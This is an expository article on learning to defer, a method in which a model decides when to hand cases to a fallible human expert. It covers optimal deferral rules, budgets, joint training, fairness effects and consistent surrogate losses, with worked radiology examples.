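# Learning to defer to fallible human experts

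## What learning to defer is and when deferring is optimal

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. Training produces a predictor and a rule for whether to use its answer in each case or defer to the human, whose answer is then final. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method under this name, and *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) studies much the same problem as "algorithmic triage". The "expert" is the human who answers when the model defers. Experts make mistakes, sometimes more than the model does, so a good rule must account for where they make them.

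Content moderation is a familiar use of learning to defer. On large online platforms, an algorithm filters out material that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). Most other examples come from medicine. In all of them, either the model or a person answers each case, but not both. This distinguishes deferral from two other ways of teaming people with models: showing the model's output to a person who then decides, and merging the two answers by a formula (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). Keeping the answers separate has a practical benefit, because people who see a model's suggestion tend to rely on it too much when it is wrong (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023, *Who Should Predict?*).

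Splitting cases between an algorithm and human experts can reduce errors even when one is better on average. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined photographs of the retina that doctors and an algorithm had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's 4%, but giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small set of others. Some of the gain also came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining photographs, so that several doctors could grade the same one.

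### The setting

A hospital might want to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each X-ray is an input x with a true label y from a fixed set, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. A classifier h predicts a label h(x), and a rejector r assigns x a value of 0 or 1. If r(x) = 0, the system's answer is h(x). If r(x) = 1, the case goes to the radiologist, whose answer m becomes the system's answer.

The radiologist may have extra information z that the model does not, such as the patient's history. Mozannar and Lang's group point out that the data do not contain z. The training set consists of triples (x, y, m) of a film, its true label, and what the human said about it. The labels y and m are distinct even when humans supply both. In the X-ray case, y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and m the reading of one radiologist outside that group.

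The system loss counts the errors of whoever answered:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all the cases that might come in. For any one film, only one of the two terms can be nonzero. If the model keeps the film, the loss goes up by one when h(x) is wrong, whatever the radiologist would have said. If the film goes to the radiologist, the loss goes up by one when m is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag also write a general version in which any loss function can replace the count of errors, which a hospital would want if a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm.

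To evaluate a system, one needs to know its coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself, as well as its loss. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target coverage of 90%, at which about 10% of cases, the deferred set, go to the human. Two systems with the same loss but very different coverage would give a radiologist very different workloads.

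### Rejection, where the human never makes an appearance

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. In rejection learning, the classifier pays a fixed penalty c each time it declines, and the problem does not include what happens to the case afterwards. The optimal rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a form of the rule in which the classifier answers when the expected loss of its best answer is below the penalty and declines when it is above. If every error has a loss of 1, the classifier should answer only when the most likely label has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. The classifier then answers whether the probability is 0.88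 or 0.96.

Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is the special case of deferral in which the expert has constant loss. If the deferral loss includes a penalty γ for each deferral, a deferred case adds the human's loss on that case plus γ to the objective. When the human's loss is the same number α on every case, each deferred case adds the constant α + γ, and the objective becomes the rejection objective with penalty c = α + γ. A rejection rule therefore assumes that the person who receives the rejected cases has the same loss on all of them.

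Their example of constant loss is an oracle, an expert who is never wrong. If each answer has a loss of either 0 or 1, an expert with constant loss must be always right or always wrong. But the system loss is an average, so Chow's rule is also optimal when the expert is equally likely to be right on every input. If that probability is 0.8 and deferring adds no loss of its own, each deferral has an average loss of 0.2, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 is optimal. It is hard to think of a human expert who is equally accurate on every input.

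Madras and colleagues show how a rejection rule can fail, using a hypothetical model that detects melanoma. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, so the rule hands these cases to a doctor, who can run further tests. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, deferring adds errors, and the model should answer despite being unsure. Conversely, the doctor may know some illnesses so well that the model should defer even when it is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues also argue that if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer less often on that group.

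Medical researchers nonetheless test rules that use only the model's score, with decent results. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies, three of which simulated "decision-referral" on past mammograms. In this arrangement, software clears the examinations with the lowest scores and recalls the women with the highest, and radiologists read the rest. Across all the triage arrangements in the review, the cancer detection rate held steady compared with conventional double reading, recalls fell by 11%, and the number of initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. A confidence rule can evidently save a lot of work, but it may still send the wrong cases to radiologists because it takes no account of which films they tend to misread.

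### The optimal rule

Let η_y(x) be the probability that the true label is y given the input x, and let a(x), the expert accuracy at x, be the probability that the human's answer equals the true label given x. Expert accuracy depends on the case: a radiologist's can be 0.95 on one film and 0.4 on the next, so a single overall figure cannot replace a(x).

Now fix one x. If the model keeps the case and answers h(x), the chance of an error is one minus the probability of that label. If the human answers, the chance of an error is 1 − a(x). The system loss is the average of these chances over all inputs:

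L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · (1 − η_{h(x)}(x)) + r(x) · (1 − a(x)) ]

As long as h and r may be any functions whatever, the choice at one input places no restriction on the choice at another. So one can minimise the expression in the brackets separately for each x. The classifier appears only in the first term, and that term is smallest when h(x) is the likeliest label. (If we do not defer, we may as well do our best.) What remains is to compare 1 − max_y η_y(x), the model's chance of an error, with 1 − a(x), the human's. This gives the rule that Mozannar and Sontag state:

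h(x) = the label y with the largest η_y(x)

r(x) = 1 if a(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x), and r(x) = 0 otherwise

When the two sides are equal, both choices are equally good. Treating each x separately fails when the classifier must come from a limited family, such as linear classifiers, which is a reason to train the classifier and the rejector together.

Deferring can improve accuracy when the human has information the model lacks, or when the classifier is worse than the best possible one. Suppose the radiologist sees exactly what the model sees, and gives answer y with probability q_y(x), with no further connection to the truth. Then a(x) = Σ_y η_y(x) · q_y(x), which is a weighted average of the class probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The best possible classifier would therefore match or beat any such human on every case. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the human can beat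 this classifier on x only by using the extra information z. Mozannar and Sontag add another reason to defer, which is that real classifiers learn from limited data and have limited capacity, so they fall short of the best possible one. For a classifier that is already fixed, the right comparison is between a(x) and the probability that the classifier's own answer is right, which may be well below max_y η_y(x).

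### An example with three groups of films

Suppose the hospital's films fall into three groups, and that neither the model's chance of being right nor the radiologist's varies within a group. The figures are invented. For the unusual films, the patient's history helps a great deal. The misleading films show an old scar that most people would take for pneumonia.

| Group | Share of films | Model right, max_y η_y(x) | Human right, a(x) | Human minus model |
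|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| Unusual | 25% | 0.70 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| Misleading | 15% | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The model alone is right on 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.841 of the films. The same calculation gives 0.835 for the radiologist. Their overall accuracies are nearly equal, so the interesting question is how to combine them.

| Policy | Films the human reads | Coverage | System accuracy |
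|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | none | 100% | 0.841 |
| Human alone | all | 0% | 0.835 |
| Defer whenever the model is below 0.8 | unusual and misleading | 60% | 0.871 |
| Optimal rule | unusual | 75% | 0.886 |

The confidence rule beats either the model or the radiologist working alone. The optimal rule beats the confidence rule by a further 0.015, all of it from the misleading films. The model's confidence is lowest on these films, so a confidence rule hands them over first, but the radiologist does even worse on them than the model. The optimal rule also sends the radiologist fewer films.

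Suppose a hospital uses only the radiologist's average accuracy, 0.835, which is much easier to find out than a(x), and compares it with the model's confidence on each film. The model keeps the routine films, where its confidence is 0.96, and the radiologist gets both other groups. The accuracy is again 0.871. This follows from the theorem of Madras and colleagues that deferral reduces to rejection when the human's accuracy is treated as constant. Here the rejection threshold is 0.835 instead of 0.8. Moving the threshold would not help. Any threshold that sends the films at 0.70 to the radiologist also sends those at 0.60, and a threshold between the two sends only the misleading films, which lowers the accuracy to 0.826. No rule based on the model's confidence alone can reach 0.886 in this example.

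An accuracy of 0.886 is not the highest possible if the radiologist has information, z, that the rejector lacks. Suppose that for half of the misleading films the radiologist has an older X-ray of the same patient, and is right 80% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. The radiologist's average accuracy on these films is still 0.50, and the rejector, which depends only on x, has to treat both halves alike and leave them to the model. Assume the model is right 60% of the time in each half. A rule that could use z would defer on the half with the older X-ray, gain 0.20 on 7.5% of all films, and reach 0.901. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this kind of gap disappears only if, for each x, the human's accuracy stays on the same side of the model's confidence for every value of z. This is a problem for the whole approach, because information that the model cannot see is the main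 reason to defer to a human, and the rejector would need that same information to defer well.

### Fees and budgets

So far the radiologist's time has been free. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the loss with an explicit fee c for each call on the expert, on top of whatever the expert's errors cost. The derivation goes through as before. Handing over a case now costs 1 − a(x) + c, so the system should defer when

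a(x) − max_y η_y(x) ≥ c

For a fixed classifier and any other measure of loss, deferring is also optimal when the expert's expected loss is lower than the classifier's by at least the fee.

The fee is measured in errors, so a fee of 0.2 means that the hospital would accept one more error to spare the radiologist five films. At that fee, no deferral in the example is worthwhile. Deferring an unusual film to the radiologist reduces the expected number of errors by 0.18, slightly less than the fee. Deferring all the unusual films gives a system loss of 0.114 in errors plus 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 in fees, or 0.164 in total, compared with 0.159 for the model alone.

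A penalty of 0.2 in Chow's rule sent the unusual films to the human, but a deferral fee of 0.2 does not. This is because the penalty is a single constant that has to cover both the human's time and the human's mistakes, while the fee covers only the time and the mistakes enter separately through a(x).

To account for people who mind a machine's mistake more than a doctor's, Raghu and colleagues weight the model's errors by a factor λ. With λ = 2, the misleading films in the example go to the radiologist instead of the model, because the radiologist's 0.50 expected errors are less than the model's weighted 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. The routine films stay with the model until λ passes 2.5. Even a strong preference for human judgment can leave some cases with the model, because weighting a very low error rate adds little to it.

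Often a hospital or company has a fixed number of experts and no natural price for their time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection for online merchants, where human analysts can review only a small fraction, for example 5%, of the thousands of purchases made each day. Okati and colleagues derived the optimal policy for any fixed model when at most a share b of cases may go to the human. The policy ranks cases by the model's expected loss minus the human's and defers those above a threshold t, which depends on b and is never negative. When only errors count and the model predicts the most likely label, this means ranking by a(x) − max_y η_y(x), the same difference as before. The threshold acts as a fee for consulting the expert, set just high enough to keep deferrals within the limit. Franc and colleagues had proved a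 similar equivalence for rejection, where a fixed penalty, a minimum coverage and a maximum error rate on the accepted cases all lead to rules of the same threshold form.

A confidence rule can do real damage when there is a budget for deferral. If the radiologist in the example can read only 10% of the films, the optimal policy draws all of them from the unusual group and reaches 0.841 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.859. A policy that defers the films on which the model is least sure uses the whole budget on misleading ones and reaches 0.841 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.831, which is worse than either the model or the human alone. With a budget of 40%, the optimal policy defers only 25% of the films, since it has no reason to defer those on which the human does worse than the model. All unusual films offer the same gain in this example, so a threshold alone would select all of them or none. Choosing among them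 at random solves this, and Franc and colleagues include such a random choice in their rejection rule.

A hospital may want to impose several limits at once, such as a cap on the expert's workload and a fairness requirement. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the optimal solution for such combinations from a generalisation of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to test a statistical hypothesis.

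### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treated a(x) as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and knowing the experts' average answer on a case is not enough. Okati and colleagues prove this for squared error. Suppose a shadow on a film is 5 cm wide, and half of the radiologists measure 4 cm while the other half measure 6 cm. Their average is correct, but each radiologist is off by a centimetre, and the system will get only one radiologist's answer. The estimate also needs human answers on all sorts of cases. Leitão and colleagues note that the existing system sends fraud analysts the purchases on which the model is least confident, rather than a random sample, so the analysts' records provide little evidence of how they would do on the rest.

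The rule also assumes that a(x) does not change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from the same loss and optimal rule, but note that most earlier work treats the expert's reliability as fixed, even though people get tired. The rule further assumes that a(x) does not depend on r, so the radiologist reads a given film equally well whatever other films the rule has sent that day. Pesenti and colleagues dispute this based on an experiment with human participants. If they are right, changing the rule also changes a(x), which is one side of the comparison the rule uses.

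Finally, somebody has to find out the true label y, both for cases the model decided and for cases the human decided. With X-rays, a panel can usually supply it later. In fraud detection, Leitão and colleagues point out that a purchase can be found fraudulent only if it went through, so the company never learns whether an analyst was right to block one.

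## Why the predictor and the deferral rule are trained together

The optimal rule assumes the classifier can be any function. A real classifier comes from a limited family and learns from limited data, so the best classifier for the system may not be the most accurate by itself.

### Three ways to train the two parts

The predictor and the deferral rule can be trained separately. Raghu and colleagues left the network that graded their retinal photographs unchanged and trained two small networks, one to predict where doctors would disagree and one to predict where the grading network would differ from the doctors. They then ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions. Using this ranking, they could select 44% of the photographs with no errors by the grading network, compared with 35% when they ranked only by that network's own uncertainty. A ranking based on the true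 error rates did much better, which suggests that predicting errors well might help more than small improvements in diagnosis. A common variant trains one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the predicted chance that the expert is right is higher than the first model's confidence in its label.

Joint training adjusts the classifier and the rejector at the same time, using a single loss. If the rejector is likely to defer a case, the classifier's error on it adds little to the loss. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, calls these two designs "staged" and "joint" learning and mentions a few methods that fit neither.

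Okati and colleagues alternate between assigning cases and training the predictor. They begin with a model that answers every case. In each round, they apply their ranking rule for a limited workload to the observed losses to divide the training cases between the model and the human, then update the model on the cases assigned to it. They prove that, under mild conditions, every round lowers the system loss, although the process may stop at a local minimum. Dividing the cases this way requires the true label and the human's answer, which the system does not have for a new case, so they finish by training another network to imitate the assignments.

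### The argument for joint training

If the classifier's model class is too simple or it has too little data, fitting some cases better means fitting others worse. If the expert also does well in some region of the inputs, and the rejector can recognise this region from x, the classifier's errors there do no harm because nobody uses its answers. The classifier should then concentrate on the remaining cases, even if this makes it less accurate overall.

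Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert is always right on a group that makes up 60% of cases, and a classifier trained on all cases is right on 70% of each group. Deferring the expert's group gives a system accuracy of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. A classifier trained only on the other group might be right on 95% of that group and 50% of the expert's group. On its own, it is slightly less accurate than the first classifier (0.68 versus 0.70), but with the same deferral rule the system's accuracy rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.98.

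Okati and colleagues show that a model trained to answer every case is not the best one for the system if the cases the optimal rule would defer contribute a nonzero gradient at the trained parameters. Those parameters minimise the loss over all cases, so the average gradient is zero and the kept cases must contribute an equal and opposite gradient. A small change in the parameters would then reduce the loss on the kept cases, which are the only ones where the model's loss matters.

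### Two groups and a straight line

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the argument with two groups of points, where both the classifier and the rejector must be straight lines. In the larger group, a complicated curve separates the labels of some points, and for the others x does not contain enough information to tell the labels apart. The expert classifies this whole group perfectly, because they know the curve and have side information about the other points. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels as well as any boundary can.

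A classifier trained alone on all the points will probably fail to separate the labels in either group, because most of the points are in a group whose labels a line cannot separate. A rejector added afterwards can send that larger group to the expert, but it cannot improve the classifier on the smaller one. If the two are trained together, the rejector's line can divide the groups and the classifier's line can divide the labels within the smaller group, so the system does as well as any system could.

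Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar set-up on synthetic data. They ran 200 trials with random group sizes and positions, ten-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and a simulated expert who used the best rule for one group. The jointly trained system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than a system that compared confidence estimates from separately trained models, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. It did about as well as a system that was given each point's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert did not cover.

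### The parameter α

The gain of 6.39 points depended on a parameter α in the loss. The network gives each label y a share p_y and gives deferral a share p_⊥, and all the shares add up to 1. For a training case with true label y and expert answer m, the loss is

−(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

When the expert is wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the expert is right, the loss falls if the network puts more weight on the true label or on deferring, and α controls how much the label counts. At α = 0, training does not push the classifier to fit the cases the expert gets right.

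Mozannar and Sontag obtained the 6.39 points with α = 0. With α = 0.5 or α = 1, the joint system matched the separately trained one, because the loss still pushed the linear classifier to fit the group the expert already handled.

But the loss is Bayes consistent only at α = 1. Bayes consistency means that minimising the loss over all functions gives the optimal classifier and rejector. At the minimum, each share is proportional to the average weight on its logarithm. For α = 1 these weights are η_y(x) for each label and a(x) for deferring, so the largest share corresponds to the optimal decision. For any other α, the weight on label y is

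η_y(x) · (1 − (1 − α) · a_y(x))

where a_y(x) is the expert's accuracy at x when the true label is y. If α is below 1, the labels get too little weight and the system defers too much. If α is above 1, it defers too little. When the expert is better at recognising some labels than others, a value other than 1 can also change which label the classifier prefers.

The hospital example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. We assume the radiologist is equally accurate on both labels within each group of films. On routine films, the model is right with probability 0.96 and the radiologist with probability 0.90. With α = 0, the weight on the best label is 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.096, which is below the 0.90 weight on deferring, so the system defers. It also defers on the other two groups, and its accuracy is the radiologist's 0.835 instead of the optimal 0.886. With α = 2, the model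 keeps every film and the accuracy is 0.841.

These calculations assume that the network can represent any function. When the classifier is too simple to fit all the cases, setting α below 1 may still work better, and Mozannar and Sontag suggest tuning α on held-out data. Their largest gain on the two-group problem came from a version of the loss that is not guaranteed to be consistent.

### Learning from few images

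They also found that joint training helped at α = 1 when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they simulated an expert who was always right on five classes and guessed at random on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for the separately trained one. With all 50,000 images, the joint system reached 93.40% and the separately trained one 92.52%.

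With 2,000 images, the joint system kept only 36% of the test images for its classifier, which was right on 71.5% of them, while the separate system kept 73% and its classifier was right on 59%. These figures imply that the simulated expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images in both systems. The separate system would probably have done better by deferring more, and better-calibrated confidences might have closed much of the gap without changing the classifier. So this experiment is weaker evidence for a specialised classifier than the difference of almost eight points suggests.

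### Results with human answers

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compared joint and separate training using recorded human answers. One task was to sort galaxies into five classes. A single volunteer's answer served as the expert's, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth. The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had read under time pressure. The loss included errors and a penalty for each consultation.

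The table shows how much joint training reduces loss, averaged over fees from 0 to 0.2. The figures are for a design that estimates the value of consulting the human and then combines the human's answer with the model's, so it does slightly more than defer.

| Task | Network | Equal error costs | Missed cancer costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | – |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | – |
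| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | – |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 1.7% |

Joint training helped small networks most, as expected, and it helped more when one kind of error counted more than another. The pattern was less consistent in a second design, where the human's answer was final. There, joint training on the galaxy data reduced the loss by 10–15% with one layer but by 29% with two.

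Wilder and colleagues compared separately and jointly trained models on lymph-node slides. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region with only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% in that region. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors than the separately trained model on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. This is the specialisation that the argument calls for, but the region contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, and the overall loss fell by only 2%.

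Okati and colleagues separated the benefit of deferring from the benefit of training the model for deferral, using a synthetic task with a simulated expert. The model had to fit a single S-shaped curve to data that switched between two such curves. When it answered every case, its average squared error was 0.0053. Adding the best deferral rule for that model reduced the loss to 0.0020, and training the model for deferral reduced it further to 0.0009. Three quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding a good deferral rule. Combining the model trained for deferral with the original model's rule gave a loss of 0.0031, which is worse than the 0.0020 the original model achieved with the same rule.

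They also tested their alternating method on tweets and galaxy images with real human labels. At the best workload limit for each dataset, it had a lower error rate than systems trained separately or with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. They used the experts' own most common answer as the true label, so an expert's "error" meant disagreeing with that answer.

### Fairness of the combined system

Madras and colleagues tested deferral on two datasets: COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended, and Heritage Health, which contains patients' medical records. They measured unfairness as the gap in false-positive and false-negative rates between two groups, defined by race in COMPAS and by age in the health data. They added a penalty for this gap to the loss and compared learning to defer with rejection learning.

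The decision-makers were all simulated by neural networks that had information the model lacked, such as a patient's main condition. In COMPAS, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the answer for those who had. The first, accurate decision-maker had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on the health data, compared with 29% and 21% for the model. Madras and colleagues made a second, biased decision-maker by rewarding a large gap between groups during training. They made a third, inconsistent one by flipping answers with a probability of 30% for younger defendants and for male patients.

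With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning, mostly because the model's own answers were fairer. With the biased one, the system counteracted the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups, and it also adjusted how much it deferred overall. The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate than the model, but the best combined systems were more accurate than either alone, and they deferred more of the cases on which the decision-maker was reliable. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup.

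These experiments support taking the expert's errors into account, but they provide little evidence on whether the classifier should specialise. For the accurate decision-maker, Madras and colleagues report results from thresholds fitted to an already trained model. For the inconsistent one, they trained the classifier and rejector together, but their method can stop the rejector's gradient from reaching the classifier, which keeps it a good predictor on its own. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a classifier trained without that gradient does not adapt to the expert.

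Without a penalty for unfairness, a combined system can be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag showed this on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They compared how often harmless tweets in African-American English and in other varieties of English were wrongly flagged. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with the same accuracy on both groups. For a system that chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidences, the gap was 0.449.

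The gap can grow because it depends on which tweets go to the classifier and which go to the expert. For example, if the classifier confidently flags harmless tweets from one group, those tweets never reach the expert and the mistakes remain. If the classifier is unsure about harmless tweets from the other group, the expert receives them and corrects the mistakes.

Joint training reduced the gap to 0.294, which was still larger than the gap for the classifier alone. System accuracy was almost the same with joint training as with comparing confidences (93.4% and 93.2%). When the simulated expert was less accurate on tweets in other varieties of English, joint training had a larger gap than comparing confidences (0.231 compared with 0.15). Joint training therefore doesn't replace measuring the fairness of the whole system or including a fairness requirement in its training.

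### When separate training does as well

If the model class is rich enough and data are ample, separate training reaches the same optimum as joint training. The optimal classifier picks the most likely label whatever the expert does, so specialising cannot improve a classifier that has learned to do this. Mozannar and Sontag accept that comparing separately trained confidences is also consistent.

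*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much worse separate training can do than joint training when the model class is limited. The bounds depend on the complexity of each class, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. Let d_H be the VC dimension of the classifier class and d_R that of the rejector class. For any such classes, some combination of data and expert gives separate training a system loss at least 1/(d_H + 1) higher than joint training. For well-chosen classes, the difference is never more than d_R/d_H.

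With d_R = 5 and d_H = 10, these bounds are about 9 and 50 percentage points. With d_H = 1,000, they are about 0.1 and 0.5 points, so joint training can gain little when the classifier is flexible. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew. But the bounds describe the worst case and assume that training finds the best functions for the true distribution, so they may not apply when a large network learns from a small dataset.

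Scarce data can favour either design. Joint training needs the expert's answers, while a separately trained classifier can learn from every case with a true label. Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training did better when the expert had answered only a small share of the training cases. Training the classifier on all the labels first, and then jointly on the expert's cases, helped but still did worse than separate training when expert answers were scarcest.

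More recent work has strengthened the case for training the predictor and the deferral rule separately when the model is large. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves that, for classifiers that may abstain for a penalty, joint and two-stage training reach the same optimum as the sample grows. In its experiments two-stage training did better, probably because its loss is easier to minimise. Joint training also requires retraining the predictor, which can take days or months for a large model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proposes a loss that estimates the labels and the expert's usefulness separately, and that works with either joint training or a frozen predictor.

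Leitão and colleagues object to specialisation itself, because the classifier's answers on deferred cases may still be useful. Fraud analysts often look at the model's score when they review a purchase, and a classifier that has not learned from such purchases cannot give them a useful score. Specialisation also makes the system brittle, because if half the analysts leave, the classifier has to decide cases that its training neglected. Okati and colleagues found a loss of 0.0031 when they paired a specialised model with the wrong rule, which shows how this sort of mismatch can cancel the benefit of specialisation.

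Joint training therefore helps most when the predictor is small, expert answers are plentiful, and the division of work is unlikely to change. Some predictors are deliberately kept small so that people can read them. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) uses readable decision trees and defers the remaining cases to a black-box model instead of a human. Its training method alternates between fitting the black box and fitting a tree, giving more weight each time to cases in or near the deferred region. Here the black box is the one that specialises, since it can be retrained for the cases it receives.

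## Loss functions that recover the optimal rule

Gradient descent cannot minimise the system loss directly, so joint training needs a different loss. A network computes a score for each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest score. A small change to the weights usually leaves the highest-scoring answer the same on every training case, so the number of errors does not change and the gradient is zero. When a highest-scoring answer does change, the number of errors can jump. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, note that minimising the system loss directly is generally intractable for complex model classes.

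Ordinary classification has the same problem, and the usual solution is cross-entropy. The network turns its scores g_i into positive shares p_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j), which add up to 1, and the loss on a case with true label y is −log p_y. This loss is smooth and falls as the true label's share rises. Its average over all cases with input x is lowest when each label's share equals its probability η_y(x), so the most likely label gets the largest share. Cross-entropy is therefore a good surrogate for the number of classification errors, and learning to defer needs a similar surrogate for the system loss.

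### What Bayes consistency promises

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate loss as Bayes consistent if, for any sequence of classifiers and rejectors whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest value that any functions can reach, the system loss also approaches its lowest possible value. This has to hold whatever the distribution of cases and however the expert behaves. Unlike this definition, a consistency bound also constrains how fast the system loss falls, by limiting the remaining gap in system loss in terms of the remaining gap in surrogate loss.

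Consistent losses were hard to find. Mozannar and Sontag started from work on rejection learning that trained a classifier and a separate rejector. That work had consistent losses for two labels, but a later paper had shown that the same construction cannot be consistent for more than two.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. With K real labels, the system has K + 1 possible actions: it can answer with any of the K labels, or it can defer, which we write as ⊥. On a training case with true label y and expert answer m, the actions have these costs:

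c(i) = 1{i ≠ y} for each label i

c(⊥) = 1{m ≠ y}

The cost of the chosen action is exactly the system loss on that case. Learning to defer is now a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. For problems of this kind, with any non-negative costs, Mozannar and Sontag propose a generalised cross-entropy:

−Σ_i (max_j c(j) − c(i)) · log p_i

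The sum runs over all K + 1 actions. Each logarithm is weighted by the largest penalty among the actions minus that action's own penalty, so actions with small penalties get large shares. The weights are never negative, which makes the loss convex in the scores.

With two or more labels, at least one label is always wrong, so the largest cost is 1. The true label then has weight 1 and every wrong label has weight 0. Deferring has weight 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. The loss becomes

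−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

which is the loss from the previous section with α = 1. To use it, one adds a single output to an existing network and changes the training loss. The expert's answer enters only through whether it was right, so the network never has to predict which mistake the expert would make.

### Where the minimum lies

Fix an input x and average the loss over the true labels and expert answers that can occur with it. The average of 1{m = y} is the expert accuracy a(x), whatever extra information the expert used. The average loss is

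−Σ_y η_y(x) · log p_y − a(x) · log p_⊥

If the network can represent any function, we can choose the shares at x freely as long as they add up to 1. Suppose we move a tiny amount from one share to another. The first term's loss rises at a rate equal to its weight divided by its share, and the other's falls at the corresponding rate. At the minimum no such move helps, so the ratio of weight to share must be the same for every action. The weights add up to 1 + a(x), which gives

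p_y = η_y(x) / (1 + a(x))

p_⊥ = a(x) / (1 + a(x))

All the shares have the same denominator, so they rank in the same order as the probabilities. The most likely label therefore has the largest share of any label, and p_⊥ is at least as large as that share exactly when a(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x), which is the optimal rule's condition for deferring.

For example, suppose there are two labels with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. Dividing these three numbers by their sum, 1.8, gives shares of about 0.33 and 0.22 for the labels and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. If the expert's accuracy were 0.5, the shares would be about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the system would answer with the first label. The shares differ from the label probabilities. In the first case, the more likely label has a share of 0.33 but a probability of 0.6.

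The same formula gives the following shares for the three groups of films in the hospital example.

| Group | Likelier label | Other label | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 | Model answers |
| Unusual | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 | Radiologist answers |
| Misleading | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Model answers |

These are the optimal decisions, with a system accuracy of 0.886. But the decision on routine films is close. Dividing by 1 + a(x) nearly halves every difference when the expert is good, so the model's advantage on these films shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. If the network's shares for the more likely label and for deferring were each off by 0.02 in the wrong direction, all the routine films would go to the radiologist and the accuracy would fall to 0.850.

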